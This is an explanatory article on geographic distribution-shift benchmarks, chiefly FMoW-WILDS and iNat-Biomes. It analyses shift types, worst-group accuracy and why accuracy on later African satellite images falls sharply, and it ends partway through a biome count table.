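# Geographic distribution-shift benchmarks: what FMoW-WILDS, iNat-Biomes and similar datasets test

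## Distribution shift, domains and worst-group accuracy

Geographic distribution-shift benchmarks are sets of labelled images used to test whether a machine-learning model works equally well in different parts of the world. Each image is tagged with its origin, such as a continent, country or type of ecosystem, and sometimes the individual camera. A distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data it receives afterwards. Such shifts are common between places because buildings, crops and wildlife vary, and because image collections cover the globe very unevenly. In *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts*, Crasto and Rolf (2025) use the term geographic distribution shift for a change in the distribution of locations on Earth between training and use. They give crop-yield estimation, the detection of damaged buildings and biodiversity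 monitoring as examples of fields with little training data from some regions.

*WILDS*, by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), is a benchmark of ten datasets with distribution shifts like those that occur in practice. One of them, FMoW-WILDS, contains satellite images in 62 categories of building and land use, such as shopping malls, road bridges and schools. Koh and colleagues trained a standard neural network on images from before 2013 and tested it on images from 2016 onwards. The network correctly classified 55.7% of the images from the Americas but only 32.3% of those from Africa. Its accuracy over the whole test set was 53.0%, a figure that doesn't reveal the much lower accuracy on African images.

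A gap like that could have several causes. The network had few African images to learn from. African buildings may look different from American ones, or the mix of buildings may differ. The African images may also be harder for any model to classify, however it was trained. These explanations call for different remedies, and distinguishing between them requires some formal terms.

### Data as a mixture of domains

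A domain is a labelled source of data, such as a region, a year or a camera, with a distribution of its own. Write P_d for the distribution of domain d over pairs of an input x (here, an image) and a label y (its category). Koh and colleagues treat the training data as a blend of domains:

P_train = Σ_d q_train(d) · P_d

The weight q_train(d) is the share of the training data that comes from domain d, and the weights add up to one. The test data are a blend from the same list of domains, with other weights:

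P_test = Σ_d q_test(d) · P_d

In this model, the domains stay fixed and only their weights change. The kind of problem depends on which weights are zero.

In domain generalisation, every domain in the test data has a training weight of zero, so the model has seen no examples from the sources it is tested on. The wheat dataset in WILDS works this way, with training photographs of wheat fields from one set of countries and test photographs from others. In a subpopulation shift, every test domain has some training weight, but the proportions differ between training and test. For example, if African images make up 5% of a training set and a researcher scores the model on African images alone, the weight of Africa goes from 0.05 to 1. A good score under a subpopulation shift is evidence that the model handles changed proportions of familiar places, but much weaker evidence that it handles places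 missing from the training data.

FMoW-WILDS tests on years that do not occur in training, but all five of its world regions do, so Koh and colleagues describe it as domain generalisation over time combined with subpopulation shift over regions. This description depends on what counts as a domain, because every test domain is new if a domain is a year and region together, but none is new if a domain is a region alone. Any definition also leaves borderline cases, such as a country that counts as seen with only three training images.

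Later papers do not always observe this distinction. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) describes FMoW-WILDS as a test on 17 held-out countries, which would make it domain generalisation over places, but Koh and colleagues split the data by year, with all five regions in every part. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) uses "subpopulation shift" in a narrower sense, for cases where a misleading feature correlates with the label in most of the data, and the groups are the examples where that feature helps and those where it hurts. The broader sense, which is the one that matters for geographic benchmarks, requires only that the proportions of the groups differ between training and test data.

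### What can differ between one place and another

The weights describe how much of the data comes from each place, but not how the African images differ from the American ones. To describe that difference, it helps to factor the distribution as P(x)·P(y|x) or as P(y)·P(x|y) and ask which factor changes between regions.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the relation between input and label, P(y|x), stays the same. For example, planting density, wheat varieties and light differ between regions, but what counts as a head of wheat does not. Researchers can measure this kind of shift before training a model. In *Quantifying geographic domain shift to decouple the geospatial transferability of human mobility*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured it for models that generate commuting flows, which they trained in one US state and applied to counties in others.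 They measured how much a county's demographic and land-use features reveal about whether it belongs to the training or the target area, and how strongly similar features cluster in space. Both measures helped to explain how well a model transferred. Transfer was also asymmetric, so a good result in one direction did not guarantee a good result in the other.

A label shift changes how common the categories are, P(y), while the appearance of each category, P(x|y), remains the same. The African images in FMoW-WILDS include a much smaller share of recreational facilities than the rest, and a much larger share of single-unit homes. A classifier that has learned the category frequencies of the other regions will tend to predict "recreational facility" too often on them. By Bayes' rule, P(y|x) is proportional to P(x|y)·P(y), so even a pure label shift alters the best guess for an ambiguous image.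 The shift to African images is unlikely to be a pure label shift, since African homes and sports grounds would have to look just like those elsewhere.

Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), so the same input now goes with a different label. A metal roof may be a sign of wealth in one country and of poverty in another. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) created a concept shift deliberately by leaving education out of census data. They trained a model on data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job, and accuracy fell from 70% to 61% when they applied it in Maryland. People in Maryland tend to have more education, so two people with identical records have different chances of employment in the two states. When they put education back and retrained on West Virginia alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

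Concept shift is the hardest of these to deal with because the training data are wrong about the new place, not just sparse. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels. How much this matters for images is less clear. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) treats covariate shift as typical of computer vision, because human labels are consistent from image to image, and concept shift as typical of tables with missing variables. That seems right when a person could name the object by looking at the picture. It is less convincing for a task such as estimating household wealth from a satellite image, where the label comes from a survey and the image shows only part of what determines it.

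A change in domain proportions alone can also create a concept shift. Suppose 80% of metal-roofed households are well off in country A and 30% in country B, such roofs are equally common in both, and nothing in the image reveals the country. If 90% of the training data come from A, 75% of the metal-roofed households in them are well off. If 90% of the test data come from B, that share falls to 35%, even though neither country has changed. A model that also receives each image's coordinates could distinguish the two countries.

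### Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. It picks the model parameters θ that make the average loss over all n training examples as small as possible, where the loss ℓ is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is:

θ_ERM = argmin over θ of (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(θ; x_i, y_i)

Grouped by domain, this average is Σ_d q_train(d) · R_d(θ), where R_d is the average loss within domain d. A domain with 5% of the data therefore gets 5% of the weight. According to Crasto and Rolf, the model may then fail to learn features that are useful only in a domain with little data, or it may rely on accidental patterns in the domains with the most data.

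To see whether that has happened, researchers score the model separately on each group, a group being a domain or a set of domains. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of these scores:

worst-group accuracy = min over g of Acc(g)

On FMoW-WILDS the groups are world regions, so worst-group accuracy is usually called worst-region accuracy. Average accuracy has more than one definition. It can be the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly, which gives large groups more weight, or the unweighted mean of the group scores. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) reports both for FMoW-WILDS, and includes a leftover category of images, "Other", in overall accuracy but not in the regional mean or the worst-region score. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) uses a third definition, which weights the group scores by group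 size in the training data.

The choice matters, as an invented example with three regions and 1,000 test images makes plain.

| | Test images | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 700 | 60% | 70% |
| Region B | 200 | 55% | 60% |
| Region C | 100 | 50% | 35% |
| Overall accuracy | 1,000 | 58.0% | 64.5% |
| Unweighted mean of regions | | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Worst-group accuracy | | 50% | 35% |

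Model 2 gains 70 correct answers in region A and 10 in region B, and loses 15 in region C. Overall accuracy rises by 6.5 points, worst-group accuracy drops by 15 points, and the unweighted mean does not change. If the training data have the same proportions, ERM will generally favour Model 2. Real results can show the same trade-off between overall and worst-group accuracy. On iNat-Biomes, a set of species photographs in 14 types of ecosystem, Crasto and Rolf measured 58.8% on average and 53.1% in the worst group for ERM. A variant with a separate output layer for each ecosystem type, blended according to location, reached 65.2% on average but 47.0% in the worst group.

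Taking the minimum accuracy across groups has a mathematical justification as well as a fairness one. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) considers the worst expected loss over every possible test mixture of a fixed list of groups. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the largest of them, and the worst mixture is always a single group with all the weight. A model with a worst-group accuracy of 50% will therefore get at least 50% on any mixture of the same groups, apart from sampling error. Average accuracy doesn't provide this lower bound. In the same paper, an ERM model averaged 97.3% on Waterbirds, an artificial dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, but got 60.0% in its worst group.

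The guarantee covers only the listed groups, and only while the distribution within each group stays the same. It does not cover a region that nobody scored, or a change within a region, such as a shift from African cities to African villages in the test set. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation* tested this on Waterbirds by changing the mix of species within the minority group, and worst-group accuracy fell substantially for most of the existing methods it compared.

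### What a drop in accuracy can mean

Test data from the training distribution are in-distribution (ID), and test data from a different distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD). Koh and colleagues argue that the difference between ID and OOD accuracy is an ambiguous measure of the harm done by a shift, because the OOD data may be harder to begin with. In their example, heads of wheat are harder to pick out where the plants stand close together, so a detector will score lower in a densely planted region even if all its training data came from there.

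Some notation makes the problem visible. Let A(i→j) be the accuracy of a model with training data from i and test data from j. Then

A(train→train) − A(train→test) = [A(train→train) − A(test→test)] + [A(test→test) − A(train→test)]

The left-hand side is what Koh and colleagues call the train-to-train comparison, which scores one model on fresh data from its own distribution and on data from the new one. On the right, the first bracket is the difference in difficulty between the two distributions, and the second is the accuracy lost by training on the original distribution instead of the new one. If the three accuracies are 75%, 60% and 55%, the drop is 20 points, 5 of which are due to the shift.

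Train-to-train comparison is popular because it needs no extra training and no large labelled set from the test region. It tests the same model on different images, so a gap in scores may partly reflect differences in how difficult the images are. This matters little when the domains are numerous and interchangeable, as with hundreds of camera traps divided at random between training and test, but it is a serious weakness with five continents. Worst-group scores add another problem, because the lowest scores on the two sets of images may come from different regions. On FMoW-WILDS, Africa has the lowest score on the later images but not on those from the training years. Comparing a model's worst group with its own average, another common practice, also fails to control for differences in difficulty.

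Measuring the second bracket directly would take a training set from the test region as large as the original one, which no WILDS dataset has. Koh and colleagues therefore use a mixed-to-test comparison wherever they can. They replace some of the training examples with labelled examples from the test distribution, keep the total about the same, retrain, and score both models on data from the test distribution. Because both models face equally difficult test data and have about the same amount of training data, the difference between their scores shows the effect of where the training data came from. For wheat, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 63.3%, which means that the detector could do better on the test fields when it had the right training examples. On FMoW-WILDS, the drop in worst-region accuracy is 26.0 points by the train-to-train comparison and 16.3 by mixed-to-test.

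If anything, mixed-to-test figures are too low, because the retrained model has to fit both distributions at once and Koh and colleagues kept the training settings that had worked best on shifted data.

Sometimes the comparison shows that distribution shift did not cause the gap in accuracy. Koh and colleagues used records of New York police stops to predict whether a pedestrian stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. Accuracy differed widely between locations and between racial groups, but models trained on the locations and groups with the lowest accuracy did no better on them. Koh and colleagues suspect that the data for these locations and groups are noisier, possibly because of biased policing, and they left the dataset out of WILDS.

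Neither comparison identifies the kind of shift, but Cai and colleagues offer a way to do so without retraining the model. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives the formula for a simple two-step split, which changes the inputs first and then the input-label relation. This split needs the old relation, which is unknown for inputs that never occurred in training. Cai and colleagues therefore use a classifier to distinguish training inputs from test inputs. Inputs it cannot tell apart are common to both sets, so a change in P(y|x) can be measured on them. The performance drop then splits into a part due to a larger share of hard but familiar inputs, a part due to a changed relation, and a part due to inputs that were rare or absent in training. Reweighting the existing data may be enough for hard but familiar inputs. Unfamiliar inputs call for new data, and a changed relation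 calls for new labels or adding a missing variable.

They applied this to FMoW-WILDS, using the network's internal features in place of raw pixels. For the ERM model, most of the drop came from a shift in those features. They then examined DANN, which trains a network so that its features look alike in the training and test data. With DANN, that part of the drop shrank, but the part due to a changed relation between features and labels grew much larger, and DANN did no better than ERM on the test images.

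## FMoW-WILDS: satellite images split by year and region

The images in FMoW-WILDS come from an older collection, fMoW, which Christie, Fendley and colleagues (2017) presented in *Functional Map of the World*. They wanted models to recognise the purpose of a building or piece of land, such as a hospital, a prison or a crop field. The collection contains 1,047,691 images from 207 countries and territories, each with at least one box around an object to classify. Koh and colleagues later divided part of this collection by date and scored models separately on each world region. Both steps help explain why accuracy on recent African images is so low.

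### Where the images come from

Christie and colleagues took candidate locations for each category from volunteer-made map databases such as OpenStreetMap. They removed candidates that were close together, typically within 500 metres of each other, and capped the number of locations for categories that were very unevenly distributed geographically. Crowdsourced workers then checked satellite images of the remaining locations and confirmed or rejected the category. For the confirmed locations, the team searched the archive of the satellite company DigitalGlobe for images from different dates, and discarded about 30% of them because of cloud. A smaller group of trusted annotators then drew the bounding boxes. In total, 642 people spent about 2,800 hours on the labels.

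The images form sequences, each showing one place over time. About a fifth of the sequences contain a single image and 95% contain ten or fewer. The oldest and newest images in a sequence are 3.8 years apart on average.

Despite the spacing rule and the caps, coverage is very uneven. The United States has 18,750 sequences, France 7,470 and Italy 6,985. Nigeria has 383, while Ethiopia has 58 and the Democratic Republic of the Congo 45, both fewer than Luxembourg's 133. The country counts that Christie and colleagues list add up to about 8,300 sequences for Africa, or roughly 7% of the total. More than half of those come from Algeria, Egypt, South Africa and Libya, so the African data are mostly from the north and far south of the continent.

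The categories are uneven too. The initial search found 1,938 usable locations for wind farms in the United States, but few stayed in the dataset, probably because crowd annotators had trouble seeing tall, thin towers from directly above. Barns are mostly European because volunteers had tagged barns there on OpenStreetMap. Flooded roads and rubble needed special search procedures, including the reuse of data from humanitarian campaigns, which also skewed their geography.

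Christie and colleagues tested how well a network could predict categories from metadata alone, without the image. The metadata included the map zone, the date and time, the angles of the satellite and sun, and the size of the bounding box. They measured performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses objects of a category or assigns the category to other objects. The network averaged only 0.19, but it reached 0.54 on wind farms and 0.63 on flooded roads. Some of this performance may come from box sizes rather than geography, but the place and date of an image clearly carry information about its category, so dividing fMoW by either should produce a label shift.

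### How WILDS divides the images

The original fMoW splits had no deliberate distribution shift. Christie and colleagues balanced them by map zone, image resolution, viewing angle, number of views and category, so that the validation and test sets would resemble each other and the training set. Koh and colleagues kept the division into training, validation and test locations but split each part by date. They had in mind that labelled satellite images are always older than the images a model will later have to classify, and that some regions have much less labelled data than others.

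The training set has 76,863 images from before 2013. The original validation set provides 11,483 ID validation images from before 2013 and 19,915 OOD validation images from 2013 to 2015. The original test set provides 11,327 ID test images from before 2013 and 22,108 OOD test images from 2016 and 2017.

These five parts add up to 141,696 images, the figure in *Contextual Vision Transformers for Robust Representation Learning* (2023). Other papers give 523,846, which also appears in the overview of WILDS, but that is the size of the whole colour version of fMoW. The benchmark is smaller partly because Koh and colleagues removed every image from 2013 or later at a training location to create the gap in time. fMoW has many recent images. *OT on the Map* (2026), which studies how to measure differences between places, uses 152,196 fMoW images from 2016 and 2017 in only 25 countries or regions,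 more than the entire benchmark.

No location appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets, so a model can't score well by memorising a site. It might still benefit from having trained on a nearby one, since fMoW locations can be little more than 500 metres apart. The ID and OOD parts of the test set may also show the same places on different dates.

Koh and colleagues simplified the task in two ways. They shrank every image to 224 by 224 pixels, although the originals can be thousands of pixels wide, and they treated each image as a separate example instead of using the sequences of images of the same place. When Christie and colleagues combined a network's predictions over all the images of a place, its average F1 rose from 0.618 to 0.678. A model on FMoW-WILDS therefore has less information than a person with the full archive would.

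All five regions occur in every part of the benchmark, in the numbers that Crasto and Rolf counted:

| Region | Training, before 2013 | OOD validation, 2013–2015 | OOD test, 2016–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 34,816 (45%) | 7,732 (39%) | 5,858 (26%) |
| Americas | 20,973 (27%) | 6,562 (33%) | 8,024 (36%) |
| Asia | 17,809 (23%) | 4,121 (21%) | 4,963 (22%) |
| Oceania | 1,641 (2%) | 693 (3%) | 666 (3%) |
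| Africa | 1,582 (2%) | 803 (4%) | 2,593 (12%) |
| Other | 42 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 76,863 | 19,915 | 22,108 |

Africa's share of the images rises from 2% in training to 12% in test, while Europe's falls from 45% to 26%. Worst-region accuracy excludes the leftover "Other" category, a rule that *Chaos Is a LADDER* takes from the official WILDS scoring code. "Other" has four test images, so a single mistake would change its score by 25 points.

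Africa has the fewest training images in the counts above, 59 fewer than Oceania. Koh and colleagues say Oceania has the fewest, but the counts are probably right because they are exact and come from the default training set. The order matters little, because the two regions have almost the same amount of training data and very different results.

### Baseline accuracy by region

Koh and colleagues used DenseNet-121 as their baseline, a 121-layer image network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They trained it further on the FMoW-WILDS training set by ERM for up to 50 passes, and used the OOD validation set to decide when to stop. They averaged the results over three runs with different random seeds.

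| | ID test, before 2013 | OOD test, 2016–2017 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% | −2.8 |
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% | −3.5 |
| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% | −5.7 |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% | −10.8 |
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% | −36.8 |
| All images | 59.7% | 53.0% | −6.7 |
| Worst region | 58.3% | 32.3% | −26.0 |

Africa is one of the two regions with the highest accuracy on the earlier images, but on the later ones it is more than 20 points below every other region, with about 840 correct answers out of 2,593. The other four regions are within four points of each other on the later images.

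Accuracy in Africa fell by 36.8 points, from 69.1% on the earlier images. Worst-region accuracy fell by less, 26.0 points, because Europe had the lowest average on the earlier images. (The worst-region figure for those images, 58.3%, is slightly below Europe's 58.4% because Koh and colleagues took the lowest region in each run before averaging.) The earlier African test set is small, so 69.1% is a rough figure, but sampling error could not plausibly explain so large a drop.

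The result is also stable across training runs and methods. An earlier version of the paper by Koh and colleagues reports 67.4% accuracy on the earlier African images and 31.7% on the later ones, from separate runs of the same experiment. Three training methods designed for distribution shift gave about 69% to 70% on the earlier images and 30% to 32% on the later ones. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared ID and OOD accuracy on FMoW-WILDS for 162 models, from classical methods to modern neural networks. After a standard rescaling of both axes, the points lay almost on a straight line, with an R² of 0.984 (1 is a perfect fit). Models with similar accuracy on the earlier images thus had similar accuracy on the later ones, so the size of the overall drop seems to depend mainly on the data.

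Accuracy declines further as the images get newer. At the validation locations, average accuracy fell from 61.2% before 2013 to 59.5% in 2013 to 2015, while worst-region accuracy fell from 59.2% to 48.9%. At the test locations, both fell much more by 2016 and 2017. Average accuracy was 48.1% on images from 2017, which make up a little over a quarter of the OOD test set. This implies an accuracy of about 55% for 2016. Some of the decline may reflect the growing share of African images rather than the passage of time.

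### The average drop and the mix of regions

The region counts and the regional accuracies together make it possible to estimate how much of the 6.7-point fall in average accuracy comes from the changed mix of regions. Suppose the later test set had the same regional proportions as the training set. Leaving out "Other", its average accuracy would be

0.232 × 55.4 + 0.453 × 55.6 + 0.273 × 55.7 + 0.021 × 59.1 + 0.021 × 32.3 ≈ 55.2%

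where the terms stand for Asia, Europe, the Americas, Oceania and Africa. The actual figure is 53.0%. By this calculation, the changed mix explains about 2.2 of the 6.7 points, and the remaining 4.5 come from lower accuracy within the regions.

This assumes that the earlier test set has roughly the same regional proportions as the training set. That seems safe, because weighting the earlier regional accuracies by the training proportions gives 59.8%, almost exactly the 59.7% that Koh and colleagues measured.

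The answer depends, however, on the order of the steps. The calculation above changes the mix of regions after accuracy has already fallen. Changing the mix first, while each region keeps its earlier accuracy, gives

0.225 × 58.9 + 0.265 × 58.4 + 0.363 × 61.4 + 0.030 × 69.9 + 0.117 × 69.1 ≈ 61.2%

Average accuracy would then rise by about 1.4 points, since the later test set contains more African images and the network did well on those before 2013. Neither order is more correct. They give different results because African images became more common at the same time as the network's accuracy on them fell sharply.

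Africa was not a difficult region in the earlier data, so its larger share of the test images does not by itself explain the drop in accuracy. Weighting each region's drop by its share of the test images gives a total loss of about 8.2 points. Africa has 12% of those images but accounts for about half of the loss (0.117 × 36.8, or 4.3 points). Outside Africa, average accuracy drops by only about 4 points, from 59.6% to 55.7%.

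### Explaining the African drop

Koh and colleagues argue that a shortage of African training images can't fully explain the network's low accuracy on Africa, because Oceania has about as few images and still has the highest accuracy of any region on the later images. They suggest that buildings and infrastructure in Oceania resemble those in regions with plenty of data, whereas Africa is more distinctive and may have changed more between 2002 and 2018.

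Australia and New Zealand supply about 97% of Oceania's sequences in fMoW, and Papua New Guinea supplies exactly one. So a network trained largely on European and American images could plausibly classify Australian suburbs and sports grounds well without seeing many examples of them. But accuracy in Oceania fell by 10.8 points, the largest fall outside Africa, so a shortage of training images may still make accuracy less stable over time.

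The accuracy on earlier African images is stronger evidence against a simple shortage of data. The same network, with the same 1,582 African training images, classified 69.1% of the earlier images correctly. If African buildings were just too unfamiliar, it should have failed on these too. Any explanation of the drop must involve a difference between the earlier and later African images.

The earlier and later test images may differ in location. If Africa makes up about 2% of the ID test set, as it does of the training set, then about 230 of the earlier test images are from Africa, compared with 2,593 of the later ones. Few sequences in fMoW contain more than ten images, so the later images are unlikely to be mostly repeat views of the earlier places. Many of them probably show towns, or even countries, with little or no coverage before 2013. If so, part of the apparent shift over time is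 a shift between places within Africa. The earlier test images may also be close to training images, in the same few cities, which would inflate the 69.1% figure.

This remains a conjecture because Koh and colleagues do not break the African images down by country and year. Anyone could do so, since the benchmark provides the date and coordinates of every image.

Koh and colleagues used a mixed-to-test comparison to check whether the later images are simply harder. They replaced half of the training set with images from 2013 to 2018 that were kept separate from the test data. Worst-region accuracy on the later test set rose from 32.3% to 48.6%, average accuracy from 53.0% to 57.4%, and accuracy on images from 2017 from 48.1% to 54.3%. Average accuracy on the earlier test set fell by only 0.7 points.

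Retraining raised worst-region accuracy from 32.3% to 48.6%, which is 9.7 points below the original worst-region figure of 58.3%. Koh and colleagues describe the gap as shrinking from 26.0 points to 16.3, but 16.3 is the size of the improvement. Africa could still be about 20 points below its own earlier accuracy of 69.1%, since the retrained model's worst-region score shows only that Africa reached at least 48.6%.

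Koh and colleagues conclude that large differences between regions occur only when time and region shift together, and that the retrained model shows no large disparity. The second claim seems too strong. Retraining reduced the gap between the model's average and its worst region from 20.7 points to 8.8, which is still sizeable.

The retraining experiment probably changed the number of African images as well as their dates. Koh and colleagues don't report the regional make-up of the mixed training set, but the region counts allow an estimate. Half of the original training set would contain about 790 African images. African images make up 8.1% of the OOD validation and test sets combined. If the added images have the same share, about 3,100 of them are from Africa, which brings the total to about 3,900, or two and a half times the original 1,582.

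The estimate depends on which years the added images come from. The total would be about 2,300 using the African share from 2013 to 2015, and about 5,300 using the share from 2016 and 2017. In every case it is well above 1,582. Some of the 16.3-point improvement may therefore come from having more African examples of any date, and the experiment can't separate this from the benefit of recent ones.

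A fairer test would add later images from all regions but hold the number of African images at 1,582. If worst-region accuracy still rose to nearly 49%, recency would be the main cause. A second run could add later images only from Africa and use pre-2013 images for every other region, which would show whether recent images from other continents help.

Crasto and Rolf used ERM to train a much larger pretrained network, which reached 47.6% in the worst region without any later training images. This is close to the retrained DenseNet's result, so at least some of the drop comes from the limits of the 2021 baseline rather than from information missing in the older images.

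Koh and colleagues suggest that label shift may partly explain the lower accuracy on African images, which include more single-unit homes and fewer recreational facilities than images from other regions. This shift can skew the network's guesses on ambiguous images. It could also lower accuracy because single-unit homes are harder to recognise in general. In the original fMoW tests, an image-only network had an F1 of 0.69 on single-unit homes, compared with 0.91 on recreational facilities.

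This difference in difficulty is too small to explain the drop by itself. With F1 as a rough stand-in for accuracy, replacing every recreational facility in a test set with a single-unit home would lower accuracy on those images by about 22 points. The real difference between Africa and the other regions is much less extreme, yet the drop is 37 points.

A permanent difference between the mix of categories in Africa and elsewhere would have affected the earlier African images too, yet accuracy on them was high. Label shift can therefore explain the drop only if the mix within Africa changed. Koh and colleagues found no similarly large shift in category frequencies between the periods before and after 2013, but they compared frequencies only for the dataset as a whole. Africa makes up so little of the earlier data that a big change there would hardly show.

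Their comparison of Africa with other regions might reflect such a change. Of the 4,978 African images in the training, OOD validation and OOD test sets, 3,396 are from 2013 or later. If the single-unit homes are concentrated among these, the apparent difference between continents is partly a difference between periods. Counting the categories separately for earlier and later African images would show whether they are.

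The satellite WorldView-3 began operating in 2014, so the training set contains none of its images. A new sensor might produce slightly different colours or sharpness and confuse a network trained on images from older ones. Koh and colleagues looked for this effect and found no sharp difference in performance when the satellite came into use. Accuracy declined gradually over the years, which points to other causes. But their finding covers the dataset as a whole, and a sensor effect limited to African images would be harder to detect. They recommend further work on equipment changes because users may be able to control them, unlike changes in the landscape.

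**Familiar and unfamiliar images.** Cai and colleagues come closest to a direct breakdown of the drop, though for all regions together. With the method described in the previous section, they attribute the ERM model's loss as follows:

| Source of the loss | Points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| More images of kinds that are familiar but hard | 2.82 | 0.15 |
| A changed relation between features and labels | −0.04 | 0.40 |
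| Images of kinds that were rare or absent in training | 4.62 | 0.15 |

The total loss in accuracy is 7.4 points, slightly more than the 6.7 that Koh and colleagues measured. Unfamiliar images account for over 60% of the loss. Cai and colleagues caution that the boundary between hard familiar images and unfamiliar ones is somewhat arbitrary, so the safer conclusion is that nearly all of the loss comes from a change in the kinds of image. The large share of the loss due to unfamiliar images fits the mixed-to-test comparison, where newer training images recovered 4.4 of the 6.7 points in average accuracy.

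Cai and colleagues do not report their results by region, so it is unclear whether the 4.62 points from unfamiliar images are connected to the 4.3 points that the African drop contributes to the average. Later African images may well be unfamiliar, but the similarity between the two figures could be a coincidence.

The figure of −0.04 does not rule out a changed relation between image and label in Africa, because the method can measure such a change only on images that also resemble training images. Suppose a certain roof shape indicates a factory in Europe but a school in parts of Africa, and that these African images otherwise look unlike anything in the training set. The method would attribute the resulting errors to unfamiliar images, even though the roof shape's changed meaning caused them. Errors from label shift can be misattributed in the same way, because label shift also changes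 the best guess for an ambiguous image.

Cai and colleagues note that their method can measure label shift directly if it uses the labels in place of the image features. They did not do this for FMoW-WILDS. Doing so for the African images alone, before and after 2013, would help estimate how much the change in categories lowers performance.

The most likely explanation is that the later African images contain many kinds of scene that the training set barely covers. The 1,582 African training images are too few to represent a continent, and the earlier test images happen to fall within the narrow range they do cover. It is still unknown whether the new scenes come from newly covered places, new construction or a different choice of categories. If the cause is new construction, users will need to keep updating their training data, but if it is a change of places, a broader set of African locations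 might be enough, even with older images.

Grouping images by continent makes these possibilities hard to tell apart. *OT on the Map* avoids most of the time shift by using only images from 2016 and 2017. Because places within a continent vary so much, it also replaces the continents with the 25 countries or regions that have the most training images. This makes comparisons between places cleaner, but ranking by number of images tends to exclude the places with the least data. Algeria is the only African country among the top 25 when images are counted across all of fMoW.

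## iNat-Biomes: species photographs grouped by biome

iNat-Biomes contains photographs of wild plants, animals and other organisms, grouped into 14 biomes, which are broad types of land ecosystem such as tundra, desert and mangroves. The task is to name the species in each photograph. FMoW-WILDS groups its images by continent, a crude division that puts Algiers and Kinshasa in the same group. In *Robustness to Geographic Distribution Shift Using Location Encoders*, Crasto (2025) tested models that use an image's coordinates, but only on satellite images. Crasto's later paper with Rolf added the species photographs.

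### Photographs from iNaturalist

iNaturalist is a website and app where volunteers share sightings of wild organisms. An observation consists of one or more photographs with a date and a location. Other users suggest or confirm the species, and the observation becomes "research-grade" once they agree. Van Horn, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2017), in *The iNaturalist Species Classification and Detection Dataset*, turned research-grade observations into a test for image classifiers. Their 2017 edition covers 5,089 species. iNat-Biomes uses the 2018 edition, which has 8,142.

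People photograph whatever they come across and find interesting, so the number of images per species is long-tailed, with a great many for a few species and few for most. The archive behind the 2017 edition had about 54,000 categories, more than 19,000 of which had a single observation. Van Horn and colleagues kept only categories with sightings from at least 20 people. Even so, the most photographed species in their training set has 435 times as many images as the least photographed. Their best network was generally more accurate on species with more training images.

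Their validation set is much more even than the training set. For each species, they moved photographs into it until it had about 30, or a third of those available. This rule is the only reason that birds make up 37% of the training images but 22% of the validation images, while plants make up 27% and 40%.

The 2018 edition seems to have exactly three validation images for each of its 8,142 species, or 24,426 in total. The 21,784 test images in iNat-Biomes are 89% of that number, which is consistent with that total because Crasto and Rolf removed about a tenth of the images.

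### Matching photographs to biomes

Crasto and Rolf started from the copy of the 2018 edition in TorchSpatial, a benchmark for models that use location. They matched each photograph's coordinates to an ecoregion map that Eric Dinerstein and colleagues published in 2017. The map divides the world's land into 846 ecoregions, grouped into 14 biomes. Crasto and Rolf dropped the roughly 10% of images that did not match any biome, leaving 404,627 training images and 21,784 test images.

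Because the map covers only land, many of the missing images are probably of marine life or have coordinates just off the coast. Some species may therefore have lost most of their images. All 8,142 species are still possible answers, since the baseline model has 16.68 million parameters, the number a single layer needs to turn 2,048 image features into 8,142 species scores (2,048 × 8,142 weights, plus one constant per species).

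On iNat-Biomes, Crasto and Rolf trained only a small part of the system, the layers that follow the image features. The features themselves are fixed numbers that come with TorchSpatial. If they miss a detail that distinguishes two tundra plants, no training method on iNat-Biomes can recover it from the image. On FMoW-WILDS, Crasto and Rolf trained the whole image network further.

A biome label describes the natural vegetation that the map assigns to an area, which may look quite different from the place in the picture. A photograph of a pigeon in a Dallas car park is labelled temperate grassland because the city stands on former prairie. The map also draws sharp boundaries where communities of species change gradually. The number of biomes depends on the map too. Sierra, Gillespie and colleagues (2024) count nine land biomes in the world in *DivShift*, a study of plant photographs from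 western North America. Merging or splitting biomes can change which group scores lowest, and by how much.

Biomes are more uniform than continents in climate and vegetation, but not in species. The Mediterranean biome includes the Mediterranean coast and parts of California, Chile, South Africa and Australia, which have largely different native plants and animals. A model could score well on this biome mostly by identifying species in California, even if it does poorly on those in Chile.

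### How rebalancing species changes the biome shares

The counts below are as Crasto and Rolf give them. The last column divides the training count by the test count.

| Biome | Training images | Test images | Training images per test image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical moist broadleaf forests | 13,521 (3.3%) | 1,530 (7.0%) | 8.8 |
| Tropical dry broadleaf forests | 10,204 (2.5%) | 872 (4.0%) | 11.7 |
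| Tropical coniferous forests | 7,222 (1.8%) | 557 (2.6%) | 13.0 |
| Temperate broadleaf and mixed forests | 125,749 (31.1%) | 6,817 (31.3%) | 18.4 |
| Temperate conifer forests | 41,480 (10.3%) | 2,243 (10.3%) | 18.5 |
| Boreal forests | 1,237 (0.3%) | 113 (0.5%) | 10.9 |
| Tropical grasslands | 16,742 (4.1%) | 1,140 (5.2%) | 14.7 |
| Temperate grasslands | 81,881 (20.2%) | 137 (0.6%) | 598 |
| Flooded grasslands | 2,163 (0.5%) | 69 (0.3%) | 31.3 |
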